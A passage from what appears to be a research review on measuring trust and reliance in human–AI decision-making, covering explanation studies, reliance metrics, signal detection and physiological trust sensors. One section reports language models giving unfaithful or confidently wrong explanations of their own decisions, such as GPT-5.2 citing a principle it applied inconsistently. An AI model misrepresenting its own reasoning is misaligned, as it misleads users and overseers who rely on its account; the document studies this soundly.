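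*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) found a sharper conflict. Participants saw photographs of meals, and a simulated AI that was correct 75% of the time judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. Its explanations were either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. Every participant who saw explanations saw both types.

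In one experiment, 183 people took a simulation test, in which they were told how much fat was in each meal and had to predict the AI's decision. They trusted the AI more when it explained its decisions with photographs than with ingredient lists, and 62% preferred the photographs, but they predicted equally well with both (64% correct). In the other experiment, people judged the fat content themselves with the AI's advice. The 65 who saw explanations trusted the ingredient lists more, and 63% preferred them. But when the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 63% of the time with the photographs and 48% with the lists. A designer who followed the preferences in this experiment would therefore have chosen the explanation with which people did worse when the AI was wrong. Scores on the simulation test would not have helped the designer choose, because they were the same for both explanations.

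Buçinca and colleagues think this is because a simulation test makes people study the explanation, which they can skim when making a real decision. In a follow-up, they asked 11 people, mostly graduate students, to think aloud while making the real decisions. Eight preferred the photographs, as people had in the simulation test, possibly because talking made them pay more attention to the explanations. The sample is too small and narrow to be conclusive, but thinking aloud, like some other ways of asking for feedback, may change what researchers are trying to observe.

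The ratings matched performance when explanations were compared with no explanation. People who saw either type of explanation trusted the AI more and found it more helpful than people who saw only its recommendations, and they also answered more accurately (74% against 68%). But the ratings were misleading for choosing between two explanations, which is what designers most often want them for.

People also misjudge their own understanding. Psychologists use the term "illusion of explanatory depth" for the tendency to overrate how well one understands a complex system. Chromik (2021), in *Human-centric Explanation Facilities*, describes two experiments, run with four colleagues, that looked for this illusion in users of explainable AI. The AI was a random forest (a model that combines the votes of many decision trees) that predicted whether borrowers would default on a loan. Users saw a table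 of loan requests in which colours showed how far each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered the predicted risk. They rated their own understanding from 1 to 7 at several points. The 107 people who took part online gave these average ratings:

| Stage | Felt understanding |
|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the AI works | 4.61 |
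| After predicting the AI's output for eight questions | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 |

On average they got 2.66 of the eight questions right, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. Their confidence barely changed when they took the test and fell only after they saw their results. The other 40 participants worked with a moderator present, took more time, and did slightly better (2.85). They had already lowered their ratings when they had to write an explanation, which suggests that putting what they understand into words can show people the gaps in it, if they make the effort.

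The questions were hard, so discouragement may have caused some of the final drop. Everyone who took the prediction test had seen explanations, so we can't tell whether the explanations improved real understanding. The experiments show that a satisfaction survey given right after the explanations would have surveyed users when they were near their most overconfident.

Hulstijn, Tchappi and colleagues (2023), in *Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Recommender Systems*, recommend both subjective and objective measures, but judge a system's overall success by user satisfaction. This is reasonable for their example, a recipe recommender, where a user who likes the result has mostly got what they wanted. But a radiologist can be satisfied with an explanation that leads her to miss a tumour.

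### Fluent explanations from language models

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that adding text written by a language model to charts that explain an AI's decisions raised people's self-reported understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and their self-reported trust by 0.26.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, measured both users' confidence and their accuracy. They showed 28 volunteers a yes/no question with GPT-4's answer and asked them to predict GPT-4's answer to a related question. When the volunteers also saw GPT-4's explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. By Mayne and colleagues' formula, this is about 5% of the possible improvement. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model, but a two-point difference in a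 small study is weak evidence for that. Part of the rise in confidence may have come from seeing the question a second time.

The written comments help explain the small gain. Participants did well when the explanation stated a rule that also answered the new question. In other cases, a plausible detail led them to abandon a correct prediction. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one participant reasoned that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous.

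Results like these support a general argument against fluent explanations. Users can't see what happens inside a model, so they judge its explanation by how well it reads. A clear and specific explanation from a person is often a sign of competence, because it is hard to write one about something you don't understand. But language models write clearly and specifically whether they are right or wrong, so their explanations should make users more confident without making them better at telling good answers from bad ones. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) provides further evidence, finding that the more an explanation convinced people that an answer was correct, the worse they became at spotting wrong answers.

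Mayne and colleagues give the best evidence that a model's explanations of its own decisions contain real information about the model. They tested 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on yes/no decisions about subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. A panel of five models, at least three of which were also among the 18, then predicted the tested models' answers to 7,000 altered cases, with and without the explanations. Every tested model's explanations improved the predictions, with normalised gains from 11% to 37%. Explanations from a different model that had given the same answer helped less, even when that model was stronger, so fluency alone doesn't explain the gains.

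Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, on the stated principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the sexes were swapped.

The reply is convincing for structured decisions like these, but it may not extend to open-ended conversation. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations of mistakes and odd behaviour on open-ended prompts. Explanations from two Qwen models did not help other models predict how the Qwen models would behave. After training to explain themselves better, the Qwen models gave confident, specific explanations that were often wrong. These explanations improved the predictions of weak predictors but worsened those of strong ones.

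More importantly, the predictors in both studies were AI models, which process every explanation in full. Mayne and colleagues showed that the explanations contain information a careful reader can use, but Hong and Roth's volunteers became much more confident and only slightly more accurate. The two results are compatible if people take in the tone of an explanation more readily than its content. To test this, researchers could give people and AI predictors the same explanations and the same changed cases, and compare their gains.

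### Testing the same user again

A user's mental model changes with experience, so researchers need to test it more than once. But each test can teach the user something, and users may remember the questions. Researchers can avoid this by preparing several sets of cases and rotating their order. With sets A, B and C, a third of users take them in that order, a third take B, C, A, and the rest take C, A, B. If set C happens to be harder, the lower scores on it won't all fall in the last test and be mistaken for forgetting.

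Users shouldn't see their results until the study is over. Chromik's participants saw the AI's real predictions next to their own, with explanations, and one called the procedure a chance "to learn from mistakes". This feedback is good training, but it would distort the results of the next test. Even without feedback, writing down how the AI works can improve a user's understanding of it. Comparing users who take every test with a group that takes only the final one will show how much the earlier tests taught them.

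The correct answers can change too. If the developer updates the AI between tests, a user who understands the old version will appear to have forgotten how the AI works, so researchers should score each prediction against the version the user has worked with. They should also run a language model several times on each question, because its answers can vary. If it gives its usual answer only 80% of the time, even a user who always predicts that answer will be right about 80% of the time.

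As a radiologist learns the AI's habits, its explanations have less left to teach her and may eventually add nothing. Hong and Roth found a similar pattern when they used AI models to predict the answers of GPT-4 and two other language models. Explanations improved the weaker predictor's accuracy by about 31 percentage points but the stronger one's by only about 15, because the stronger one already predicted fairly well without help. (The comparison is loose, since a stronger AI model has more general ability, while the radiologist has more experience of one system.)

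Small gains among experienced users are hard to measure. If a user already predicts 19 of 20 outputs correctly, one more correct answer moves the normalised gain from 0 to 1, and one fewer moves it to −1. Researchers need to test such users on harder cases, especially the kinds they still get wrong.

Those remaining errors may be hard to correct. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, describes "knowledge shields", which are arguments that learners use to protect an oversimplified understanding. A radiologist might dismiss every surprising output as a fluke and never revise her view of the system. Her total score would stay high and steady, so researchers should also check whether she keeps failing on the same kind of case.

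A flat score doesn't show that the explanations were useless, because they may be why she predicts so well. To find out whether she still needs them, the hospital could hide the explanations on a random half of her cases. If she predicts the AI equally well without them, they no longer help her understand it. She might still use them to catch its mistakes, which the hospital would have to measure from her diagnoses.

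## Decisions, checks and overrides as signs of trust

Unlike her trust ratings and her predictions of the AI's behaviour, a radiologist's decisions show what she did with the AI's output. Her reasons are less clear. She may accept a finding because she trusts the AI, because she had already seen the nodule herself, or because she has many films left to read and little time.

### Counting changes of mind

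Suppose she reads 100 X-rays, decides whether each shows a nodule, and only then sees the AI's answer. Her answer matches the AI's on 60 of them. On the other 40, she can switch to the AI's answer or keep her own.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| She switches | 21 | 6 | 27 |
| She keeps her answer | 7 | 6 | 13 |

Her switch rate, the share of disagreements on which she adopts the AI's answer, is 27/40, or 67.5%. Her under-reliance is 7/28, or 25%, because she rejected seven of the 28 correct answers. Her over-reliance is 6/12, or 50%, because she adopted six of the 12 wrong ones. A colleague who switched on 27 of the 28 correct answers and none of the wrong ones would have the same switch rate, but with under-reliance of 1/28, or about 4%, and no over-reliance.

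*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes two measures of how often the user avoids these errors. Relative AI-reliance is the share of useful corrections that she accepts (75% here), and relative self-reliance is the share of bad advice that she resists (50%).

Many studies report only an agreement rate, which is how often the final answer matches the AI's. Hers is 87%, but 60 of those 87 matches are no evidence about reliance, since she had reached the same answer alone. Over-reliance also depends on which cases researchers count. If the AI was wrong on six of the 60 films where they agreed from the start, she ended up with its wrong answer on 12 of the 18 films it got wrong, or 67%. Researchers who show the AI's answer immediately can calculate only this higher figure, which counts six mistakes she made by herself as over-reliance.

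### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way towards the AI. The weight of advice measures how far they go:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

If the radiologist first puts the chance of cancer at 30%, the AI estimates 70%, and she settles on 50%, the weight is (50 − 30) / (70 − 30) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. The weight is 1.25 if she overshoots the advice and ends at 80%, and −0.25 if she moves away from it and ends at 20%. The measure is undefined when her first estimate equals the AI's, and unstable when the two are close. For example, moving from 68% to 74% after the AI estimates 70% gives a weight of 3.

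*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) measured weight of advice among 1,511 people who predicted whether couples would want a second date after speed dating. Participants predicted alone, then revised their predictions after seeing those of a trained machine-learning model. Some also saw an explanation of which facts influenced the model's predictions, and some learned the real outcome after each case. Learning the outcomes raised the weight of advice more reliably than explanations did, but accuracy barely improved. One reason is that feedback led people both to overshoot the advice and to contradict it. They often contradicted the model after following advice that had turned out worse than their own first guess.

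An average can hide this pattern, because weights of 1.5 and −0.5 average to 0.5, the same as for two people who each moved halfway. Ahn and colleagues chose the measure because it does not depend on whether the AI was right, which keeps the user's behaviour separate from the model's accuracy. For the same reason, it doesn't show whether a user was wise to change their mind.

### Separating judgement from readiness to accept

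A user's over-reliance can fall because she gets better at spotting bad advice or because she accepts less advice of any kind. Signal detection analysis separates these two causes. It assumes that she forms an impression of how sound each piece of advice is, and that she switches to the advice whenever this impression passes her threshold. Good advice tends to make a better impression than bad advice, but the impressions overlap.

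The analysis needs two numbers, the share of good advice she accepts (the hit rate, H) and the share of bad advice she accepts (the false-alarm rate, F):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, measured in standard deviations. The first result, d′, measures her ability to tell good advice from bad, and 0 means that she can't. The second, c, measures her response bias. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) explains that a negative c means a general tendency to accept advice and a positive c means a tendency to reject it.

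Our radiologist has H = 0.75 and F = 0.50. Since z(0.75) is about 0.67 and z(0.50) is 0, her d′ is 0.67 and her c is −0.34. A colleague who faces the same 40 disagreements switches to the AI's answer in 14 of the 28 cases where it is correct and 3 of the 12 where it is wrong. The colleague's d′ is also 0.67, so she is no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Her over-reliance is 25%, compared with the radiologist's 50%, because she is harder to persuade, with a c of +0.34.

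The more persuadable radiologist does better here, with 27 correct final answers out of 40 against her colleague's 23. Someone who switched every time would get 28, in spite of an over-reliance of 100%. This fits the conclusion of *Beyond AI advice* that readiness to accept helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when it is less accurate. So a hospital that aimed only to minimise over-reliance could make its diagnoses worse. (It might still want to, if the errors that the AI causes are the more dangerous ones.)

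In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to assess used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants also saw what the AI had concluded from each source separately. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its two sources agreed, so agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right. When participants could see that the sources agreed, they still followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. This greater readiness to follow advice could easily be mistaken for better judgement. Seeing a disagreement did not change their decisions.

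Written explanations also made people more willing to follow the advice, and they improved accuracy. Accepting more advice, whether right or wrong, tends to raise accuracy when the AI is right three times out of four. Higher accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that the explanations taught people to judge the advice.

### When the advice gets worse

*Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) reports an experiment at Paderborn University on whether people notice when advice gets worse. The 131 participants sorted images into two categories. Some distinguished photographs from AI-generated pictures, and others learned to classify abstract shapes. They all worked alone in the first session and received advice from a simulated AI in the second, one to ten days later. The advice was right about 90% of the time for the first three blocks of 24 images. Its accuracy fell to 75%,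 60% and 45% over the next three blocks, then returned to 90% for the last three. Participants rated their trust and distrust five times along the way.

Trust fell and distrust rose as the advice got worse. The ratings did not clearly change after the first drop, to 75%. They changed only after the two worse blocks, and they did not recover when the advice improved. The article's abstract gives the opposite result, but its results and discussion describe a fall in trust. *Healthy Distrust in the Context of Artificial Intelligence* (Peters, 2025) and a quotation from Peters in Paderborn University's *AI study shows* also describe a fall.

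Performance did recover fully. Peters and Scharlau infer that people used the advice as much at the end as at the beginning. Performance alone is weak evidence for this, since better advice would improve results even for people who had become somewhat warier. But participants also rated how much they used the advice, and those ratings returned to their initial level too. Someone with only the trust ratings would have expected a lasting loss of reliance.

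When the advice contradicted a participant's answer from the first session, participants adopted it 74% of the time if it was right and 35% of the time if it was wrong. Pooled across participants, these rates give a d′ of about 1.05 and a c of about −0.13, so people could tell good advice from bad to some extent and leaned slightly towards accepting it. The d′ probably overstates how well they judged the advice, because days had passed since the first answers, and a participant who now recognised a fake photograph unaided would appear to have accepted good advice.

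Peters and Scharlau used signal detection for a different purpose, to measure how well people told the two kinds of image apart (d′) with and without advice. This comparison allows for each person's own skill, which the unaided session had measured. Correct advice improved people's performance and incorrect advice worsened it. Half of the participants were told to stay sceptical and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. This instruction slightly reduced the benefit of correct advice but did not reliably reduce the harm from incorrect advice.

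Trust ratings were moderately correlated with how often people accepted the advice (0.37) and how often they switched to it (0.43). People with higher trust also gained more from correct advice and lost more from incorrect advice. Their ratings seem to have reflected a general readiness to accept the AI's advice, with little sign that they knew when to accept it.

### Deciding before or after seeing the advice

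Researchers can count changes of mind only if people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, but committing first can alter the behaviour the researchers want to measure. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe et al., 2026) compared a one-step procedure, where people saw the AI's answer immediately, with a two-step procedure, where they had to decide first. The 298 participants imagined working in a university support office and judged whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI was wrong about four of the students. Half of the participants also saw the three facts that best supported each prediction. Participants did not learn which answers were right until the end.

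A 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that deciding before seeing the AI's advice reduced over-reliance. In the study by Spillner and colleagues, deciding first instead raised the odds of accepting wrong advice by about 58%. The researchers suggest that people who had already thought about a case were more open to another opinion. The result needs replication because it depends on the AI's wrong advice about four students, who may have been unusual. Still, it shows that researchers can't assume people who decide first in a test will behave the same way in a workplace where they see the advice immediately.

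The procedure also changed what explanations did to stated trust, which participants rated on a five-point scale after the last case:

| Mean stated trust | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 3.25 | 3.09 |
| Two steps | 3.20 | 3.34 |

People reported slightly higher trust with explanations when they had decided first, and slightly lower trust when they had not. The differences are small, but a study that used only one of these procedures could have reported its result as the effect of explanations. Reliance did not follow this pattern. People who felt they knew little about the subject reported less trust but relied on the AI as much as everyone else.

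Stated trust had a correlation of only 0.25 with both the agreement rate and the switch rate. Spillner and colleagues conclude that stated trust and reliance are distinct. They are probably right, but the low correlations may exaggerate the difference. The average switch rate was 35% and the average agreement rate 73%, which implies that a typical participant initially disagreed with the AI on only about six students. One more or one fewer change of mind would therefore move that person's switch rate by about 17 percentage points. Random variation of this size weakens correlations, even between closely related measures.

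### Requests for explanations and checks of the truth

A user can also investigate advice before accepting or overriding it. In *Impact of EXplainable AI on Trust Evolution with AI Error Severity*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recorded such investigations by 280 people who screened X-ray images of baggage for items such as guns and knives. Each participant saw 12 correct AI results, then three wrong ones in a row, then 24 more correct ones. The researchers took the images from a real dataset and trained a detection model on it, but they planted the three errors themselves. The errors were misses for some participants and false alarms, in which the AI flagged a harmless bag, for others.

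After saying whether they agreed with the AI, participants could open the bag. Opening it showed the correct answer but delayed the next bag by ten seconds. The delay mattered because participants had a 30-minute limit and earned $0.15 for each correct detection. One group could also ask the AI to explain each result.

Agreement fell sharply during the three errors, but this does not by itself show that participants lost trust in the AI. They could see what was in the bag, so they could reject the wrong results whatever they thought of the AI in general. The researchers had chosen easy images for the errors so that people would notice them, and in a pilot study people screening without any AI were right 91% of the time. Lasting damage to trust would have shown up in how participants treated the correct results that came afterwards, and they agreed with those about as often as before the errors.

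False alarms and misses had opposite effects on the other two behaviours. People opened more bags and requested more explanations during false alarms, but requested fewer explanations during misses. This is probably because the two kinds of explanation differed in usefulness. The AI explained a false alarm with a picture, either a map of the area it had focused on or examples of similar objects. For a miss, it could offer only a sentence saying that it had found nothing suspicious, which gave people no new information. A drop in requests may therefore show that people had learned which explanations were useless.

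Wang and colleagues suggest that a request for an explanation could be a sign that trust is slipping if it was high, or recovering if it was low. That is plausible, but a researcher must then already know the user's level of trust to interpret the request, so the number of requests can't serve as an independent measure of trust. Researchers would need to combine it with something else, such as a brief rating or what the user does next.

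Stated trust was higher after the task than before it on most questionnaire items, despite the AI's errors. This may have been reasonable, because participants had been told in the tutorial that the AI was 84.7% accurate, and the one they worked with was right on 36 of 39 bags (92%).

### What one click means in context

Difficulty is the most common reason for misreading a change in behaviour. Suppose a radiologist moves from a clinic with mostly simple films to a ward with harder ones. Her behaviour on each kind of film stays exactly the same:

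| | Clinic | Ward |
|---|---|---|
| Easy disagreements, switches | 30, 9 (30%) | 10, 3 (30%) |
| Hard disagreements, switches | 10, 7 (70%) | 30, 21 (70%) |
| Overall switch rate | 40% | 60% |

Her switch rate has risen by half because the cases changed. Comparing easy films with easy films and hard with hard removes the illusion.

What a check indicates about trust depends on the stakes. If opening a bag takes ten seconds and missing a weapon is as bad as losing an hour, a screener should open the bag whenever the chance of an error is above 10/3,600, or about 0.3%. A screener who believes the AI is 99% accurate should therefore check every time. When errors do almost no harm, a person might never check an AI that she considers mediocre. Time pressure can also make people accept advice they would have liked to verify. A programmer who approves a coding agent's action with one click may have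 wanted to check it first.

The user's own skill also affects the switch rate, and it changes with practice. As the radiologist improves, she makes fewer mistakes for the AI to correct, so the AI is wrong in a larger share of their disagreements. If the first example had 14 useful corrections instead of 28 and the same 12 wrong ones, her switch rate would fall from 67.5% to about 63%, even if she still accepted 75% of good advice and 50% of bad advice. Having her read some films without the AI every few weeks, as Peters and Scharlau's participants did once, would show how much her own skill had changed.

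A team may reject an AI's suggestion because it trusts something else. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, observed 23 experienced trivia players in a tournament with 16 AI agents running on language models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On some questions, a team gave its own answer and then saw suggestions from two AI teammates. Teams rarely missed the chance to adopt a correct suggestion (3.9% of opportunities), and AI suggestions rarely misled them (1.7%). But when one AI was correct and the other agreed with the team's wrong answer, teams missed the chance 64.5% of the time. In a log of only the correct AI's suggestions, the team would appear to have ignored good advice, when it had believed the other AI.

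Researchers can adjust for several such conditions at once with a mixed model, which predicts each decision from the circumstances and from who made it:

log-odds of switching = baseline + AI correct + difficulty + stakes + time allowed + week + person + case

Each term raises or lowers the odds that the user switches. The person term accounts for some people being consistently easier to persuade than others, and the case term accounts for some X-rays being confusing for everybody. Spillner and colleagues included both. The week term then estimates how switching changed on comparable cases. If researchers also let the effect of "AI correct" vary by week, they can see whether users became better at telling good advice from bad or only more willing to accept it.

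The adjustment works only for conditions that somebody recorded, and some conditions do not belong in the model. The time the hospital allows for each film is a circumstance, so it should be included. The time the radiologist actually takes is partly a result of her trust, because people who trust the AI may look less carefully. Adjusting for it would remove some of the effect the researchers are looking for. Her rating of how hard each case was has the same problem if she gives it after seeing the AI's answer.

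### If reliance isn't trust, what can behaviour show?

Even with all of these corrections, a sceptic could still object that the measure does not capture trust, since people can follow an AI for other reasons. No statistical model can establish people's attitudes from their actions alone.

The objection is sound against any study that labels an agreement rate "trust", but it is weaker against tests that remove the other reasons for following the AI. Users who see the AI's answer can accept it because it looks right, but users who must choose whether to delegate a decision before seeing the answer can go only on what they expect of the AI and of themselves. Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Trust in XAI*, gave 360 people this choice. After practising with a real machine-learning classifier that was about 80% accurate, participants judged whether 20 mushrooms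 were edible or poisonous, and could delegate any of these decisions to the AI without seeing its answer. A correct decision earned 15 points, and a wrong one lost 10 or 25, depending on the group.

Abbaspour Onari and colleagues found that the share of decisions people delegated differed substantially from the trust they reported, and they consider delegation the more reliable measure. Delegation is a stricter test, but it still mixes trust in the AI with self-confidence. Someone who fully trusts an AI to be right 80% of the time should still decide for herself on every mushroom she is 90% sure about. If she delegated only the six hardest, her score would be 0.3, which would look like distrust. Asking how confident she is before each choice would help separate trust from self-confidence.

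For many purposes, how people act on an AI's advice matters more than their attitude towards the AI. A patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis is not helped by the radiologist's doubts about the AI. Measures of over-reliance and under-reliance capture the behaviour that causes such harm, so they would be worth having even if we could infer nothing about trust from them. Software that tries to predict trust from clicks, however, must also be checked against a separate measure of the attitude.

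Behaviour can also show distinctions that an overall rating would miss. A player could refuse to let an AI act alone and still want to see its suggestions. In Gor and colleagues' tournament, an AI teammate could answer some questions on its own by buzzing in, and a wrong answer could cost the team points. One AI interrupted a question about a man with a large head and a multicoloured top hat to answer "Willy Wonka", with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately muted the AI for the rest of the game. Muting stopped it from buzzing but left its suggestions visible on the questions that teams discussed together.

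## Physiological signals and eye tracking

A radiologist's clicks give evidence of trust only when she makes a decision. Sensors on her scalp, chest and fingers, and a camera that follows her eyes, can record continuously without interrupting her. None of these devices measures trust directly, so researchers infer it from signals such as sweat or eye movements.

### What the sensors record

| Sensor | What it records | Usual link to trust |
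|---|---|---|
| Electroencephalography (EEG) | Electrical activity of the brain, through electrodes on the scalp | Trust affects attention, mental effort and reactions to errors |
| Electrocardiography (ECG) | Heartbeats, and how much the time between them varies | More variation suggests calm, and calm suggests trust |
| Skin conductance | How well the skin conducts electricity, which rises with sweat | Lower conductance suggests calm |
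| Eye tracking | Where a person looks, for how long, and pupil size | People check a system more often if they trust it less |

*Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a 2024 review, reports that lower skin conductance is associated with greater trust in automation. But a radiologist's skin conductance can also be low because she is bored, or high because the patient is very ill.

Gaze has the most direct link to trust, because looking at a system is a way of checking it. *Eye-Tracking Characteristics*, a 2024 study of people supervising automated systems, explains that operators who lack trust spend extra effort verifying the information the system gives them. Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026), in *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, describe an earlier experiment in which drivers who trusted an automated parking system less spent more time watching it.

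When people read, longer looks can accompany higher trust rather than lower. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information*, found that people's eyes rested longer on health advice from GPT-4 than on advice from health professionals, and that they trusted GPT-4's advice more. Researchers therefore need to establish what a long look means in each task before using it to measure trust.

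### From raw signal to trust estimate

In *A Classification Model for Sensing Human Trust in Machines*, Akash, Hu and colleagues (2018) made an early attempt at a real-time trust sensor. They analysed EEG and skin conductance from 45 people who imagined driving a car with a simulated obstacle detector. On each trial, the detector reported an obstacle or a clear road, the participant pressed "trust" or "distrust", and the screen showed whether that was the correct choice. The detector was always right in one block of trials and right half the time in another.

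The researchers first filtered out blinks and muscle movements, which can obscure brain activity. They also smoothed the skin signal and dropped two electrodes that had picked up eye movements. They then cut the recordings into one-second windows, each overlapping the next by half, and kept those between the detector's report and the participant's response.

For each window, they calculated 149 features, which are numbers that summarise the signal, such as the average frequency of brain activity at one electrode, and used an algorithm to pick the 12 most useful. The choice of window matters too. *Multi-Modal Machine Learning for Early Trust Prediction in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), which used face images and skin conductance, predicted trust decisions better with data from six to three seconds before the decision than with data from the final three seconds.

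To train the classifier, Akash and colleagues labelled every window from the reliable block "trust" and every window from the faulty block "distrust". They based these labels on the average responses of a separate online group, so they labelled a participant's faulty-block windows "distrust" even if that participant kept trusting the detector.

Finally, the researchers trained a separate classifier for each participant on four-fifths of that person's windows and tested it on the rest. Average accuracy was 71% with the shared list of features and 79% with features chosen for each person. Both figures therefore measure accuracy within people.

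The reported accuracies are probably too high. The researchers split overlapping windows at random between training and test data, so half of a test window could also appear in the training data. Each label also covered one continuous block, so anything that changed over time, such as tiredness, could have helped the classifier tell the blocks apart.

### How well do newer sensors work?

Sun and colleagues tested classifiers on people left out of the training data, which is harder. Their 40 participants each read 12 answers to health questions and rated their trust in each answer on 13 statements. Half the answers were labelled as written by AI, regardless of their real source. The researchers split the ratings at the median into high and low trust, then trained the classifiers on all but one participant and tested them on that participant, repeating this for each person.

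The best classifier using gaze alone was right 73% of the time. Adding heart, skin and temperature measurements did not help (72%), and none of these correlated significantly with trust. The 73% figure somewhat overstates accuracy because it is the best result of ten classifiers, the worst of which scored 51%. Sun and colleagues also found that people with less trust moved their eyes more around the rating scale, but ordinary work has no rating scale to provide this clue. A sensor with 73% accuracy would misjudge a radiologist's trust on about eight of the thirty X-rays she reads in a day.

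Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, used the four sensors in the table and two more, for breathing and brain oxygen. Twelve people supervised a simulated system that looked for troop movements in satellite data. They worked with a different version of the system on each of four days and rated their trust on a slider every 45 seconds. A regression model explained about 64% of the variation in ratings from trials not used to fit it.

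The researchers held out one trial in six from every session, so the model had always trained on other trials from the same person and day. It predicted less well when they left a person out of training entirely. It's also unclear how much the sensors contributed, because the model could also use button clicks, personality questionnaires and a question about how much the participant had relied on the system. A useful comparison would be a model with no sensors that predicts each person's average rating for that day. It would do very well for the participants who reported steadily high or low trust.

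*An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference* (Qin, Prugsanapan and colleagues, 2026) used EEG alone in a similar simulated task, with ten people over four days. Its model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.60 with reported trust on held-out trials, again from the same people and days. A simpler model that treated each moment separately reached only 0.36, which suggests that modeling how trust carries over from one moment to the next helps. But the better model estimated trust at each moment partly from brain activity recorded later in the trial, which a live system would not have.

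| Study | People | Label | Result | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akash and colleagues, 2018 | 45 | Detector's reliability | 71–79% accuracy | Same people, same session |
| Sun and colleagues, 2025 | 40 | Questionnaire | 73% accuracy | New people |
| Rindfuss and colleagues, 2025 | 12 | Slider | 64% of variation explained | Same people, same days |
| Qin and colleagues, 2026 | 10 | Slider | Correlation of 0.60 | Same people, same days |

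### Drift between sessions

None of these results shows that a model trained on data from one day would work on data from another. Electrode positions vary slightly between sessions, and sleep, coffee and room temperature all affect the signals.

Studies usually correct for day-to-day changes in resting signals by recording a baseline. Rindfuss and colleagues had participants stare at a cross for two minutes before each session, and for 45 seconds before later trials. Suppose a radiologist's resting skin conductance is 4 units on Monday and 6 on Tuesday, and rises by 1 when she doubts the AI. Without a baseline, she would seem more doubtful when calm on Tuesday (6) than when doubting the AI on Monday (5). Subtracting each day's baseline corrects the order, giving 0 for Tuesday and 1 for Monday. Subtraction would not correct for weaker reactions on days when she was tired.

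In the two four-day experiments, each day also had its own version of the system, so a model could learn to identify the day from how the EEG cap sat on the head and simply predict that day's average trust. To test for drift, researchers should have people use the same AI on several days, train the model on the earlier days and test it on the last.

### Trust, or workload, stress and surprise?

The main objection to these sensors is that they respond to many things besides trust. Mental effort and anxiety both raise skin conductance, and a radiologist's heart may race because an X-ray shows a collapsed lung.

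Sun and colleagues' results illustrate the difficulty. People trusted advice less when it carried an AI label, yet the time between their heartbeats varied more while they read it, which is supposed to indicate calm and trust. Their skin was also warmer, which the researchers interpret as a possible sign of stress. (Either effect could be chance, since the researchers did not correct for the number of bodily measures they tested.)

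Stites and colleagues recorded EEG from 24 employees of Sandia National Laboratories, a US research centre, as they watched a simulated machine-learning model identify letters. The model was right 60% or 90% of the time, depending on the block. The researchers had expected an early brain response to errors to depend on trust, but that response did not appear. A later response was larger for errors by the 90% model. This could reflect greater trust, but a reliable model's errors are also rarer and therefore more surprising. In one of the 60% blocks, people with larger responses reported less trust, so the same signal would suggest high trust in one comparison and low trust in another.

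To separate trust from workload, researchers need to vary them independently. Suppose radiologists work with a reliable and an unreliable AI, each at a slow and a fast pace, and their skin conductance rises above baseline by these amounts:

| | Reliable AI | Unreliable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Slow pace | 2 | 3 |
| Fast pace | 5 | 6 |

Comparing only the top left cell with the bottom right gives a difference of 4. A researcher might attribute all of it to distrust, though 3 of the 4 units come from the pace. A classifier trained at the slow pace, with a cut-off of 2.5, would label everyone at the fast pace as distrustful. A sensor that measured trust would still distinguish the two AIs after the pace changed.

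An unreliable AI also creates extra work, so some conditions should change trust without changing the AI's output. Sun and colleagues did this by giving the same text different labels. To check for surprise, researchers could add unexpected events unrelated to the AI, such as an upside-down film. If the signal responds to these as strongly as to the AI's errors, it is probably measuring surprise. Separate ratings of trust and workload after each block would show whether the changes worked as intended.

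### A proposal for emergency teams

Emergency teams often have no time to build trust gradually. In 1996, research on temporary human teams introduced the term "swift trust" for trust that people assume at the start, based on cues such as a colleague's role, and then check as they work. For example, a firefighter may trust a paramedic she has never met, but this trust is fragile.

Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments*, apply the idea to AI teammates. They argue that people in an emergency are too busy to rate their trust or ask for a different explanation. Their adaptive explainability trust framework would use sensors to estimate the user's workload, stress and emotion. It would then combine these estimates with a score for the system's performance to classify trust as low, medium or high.

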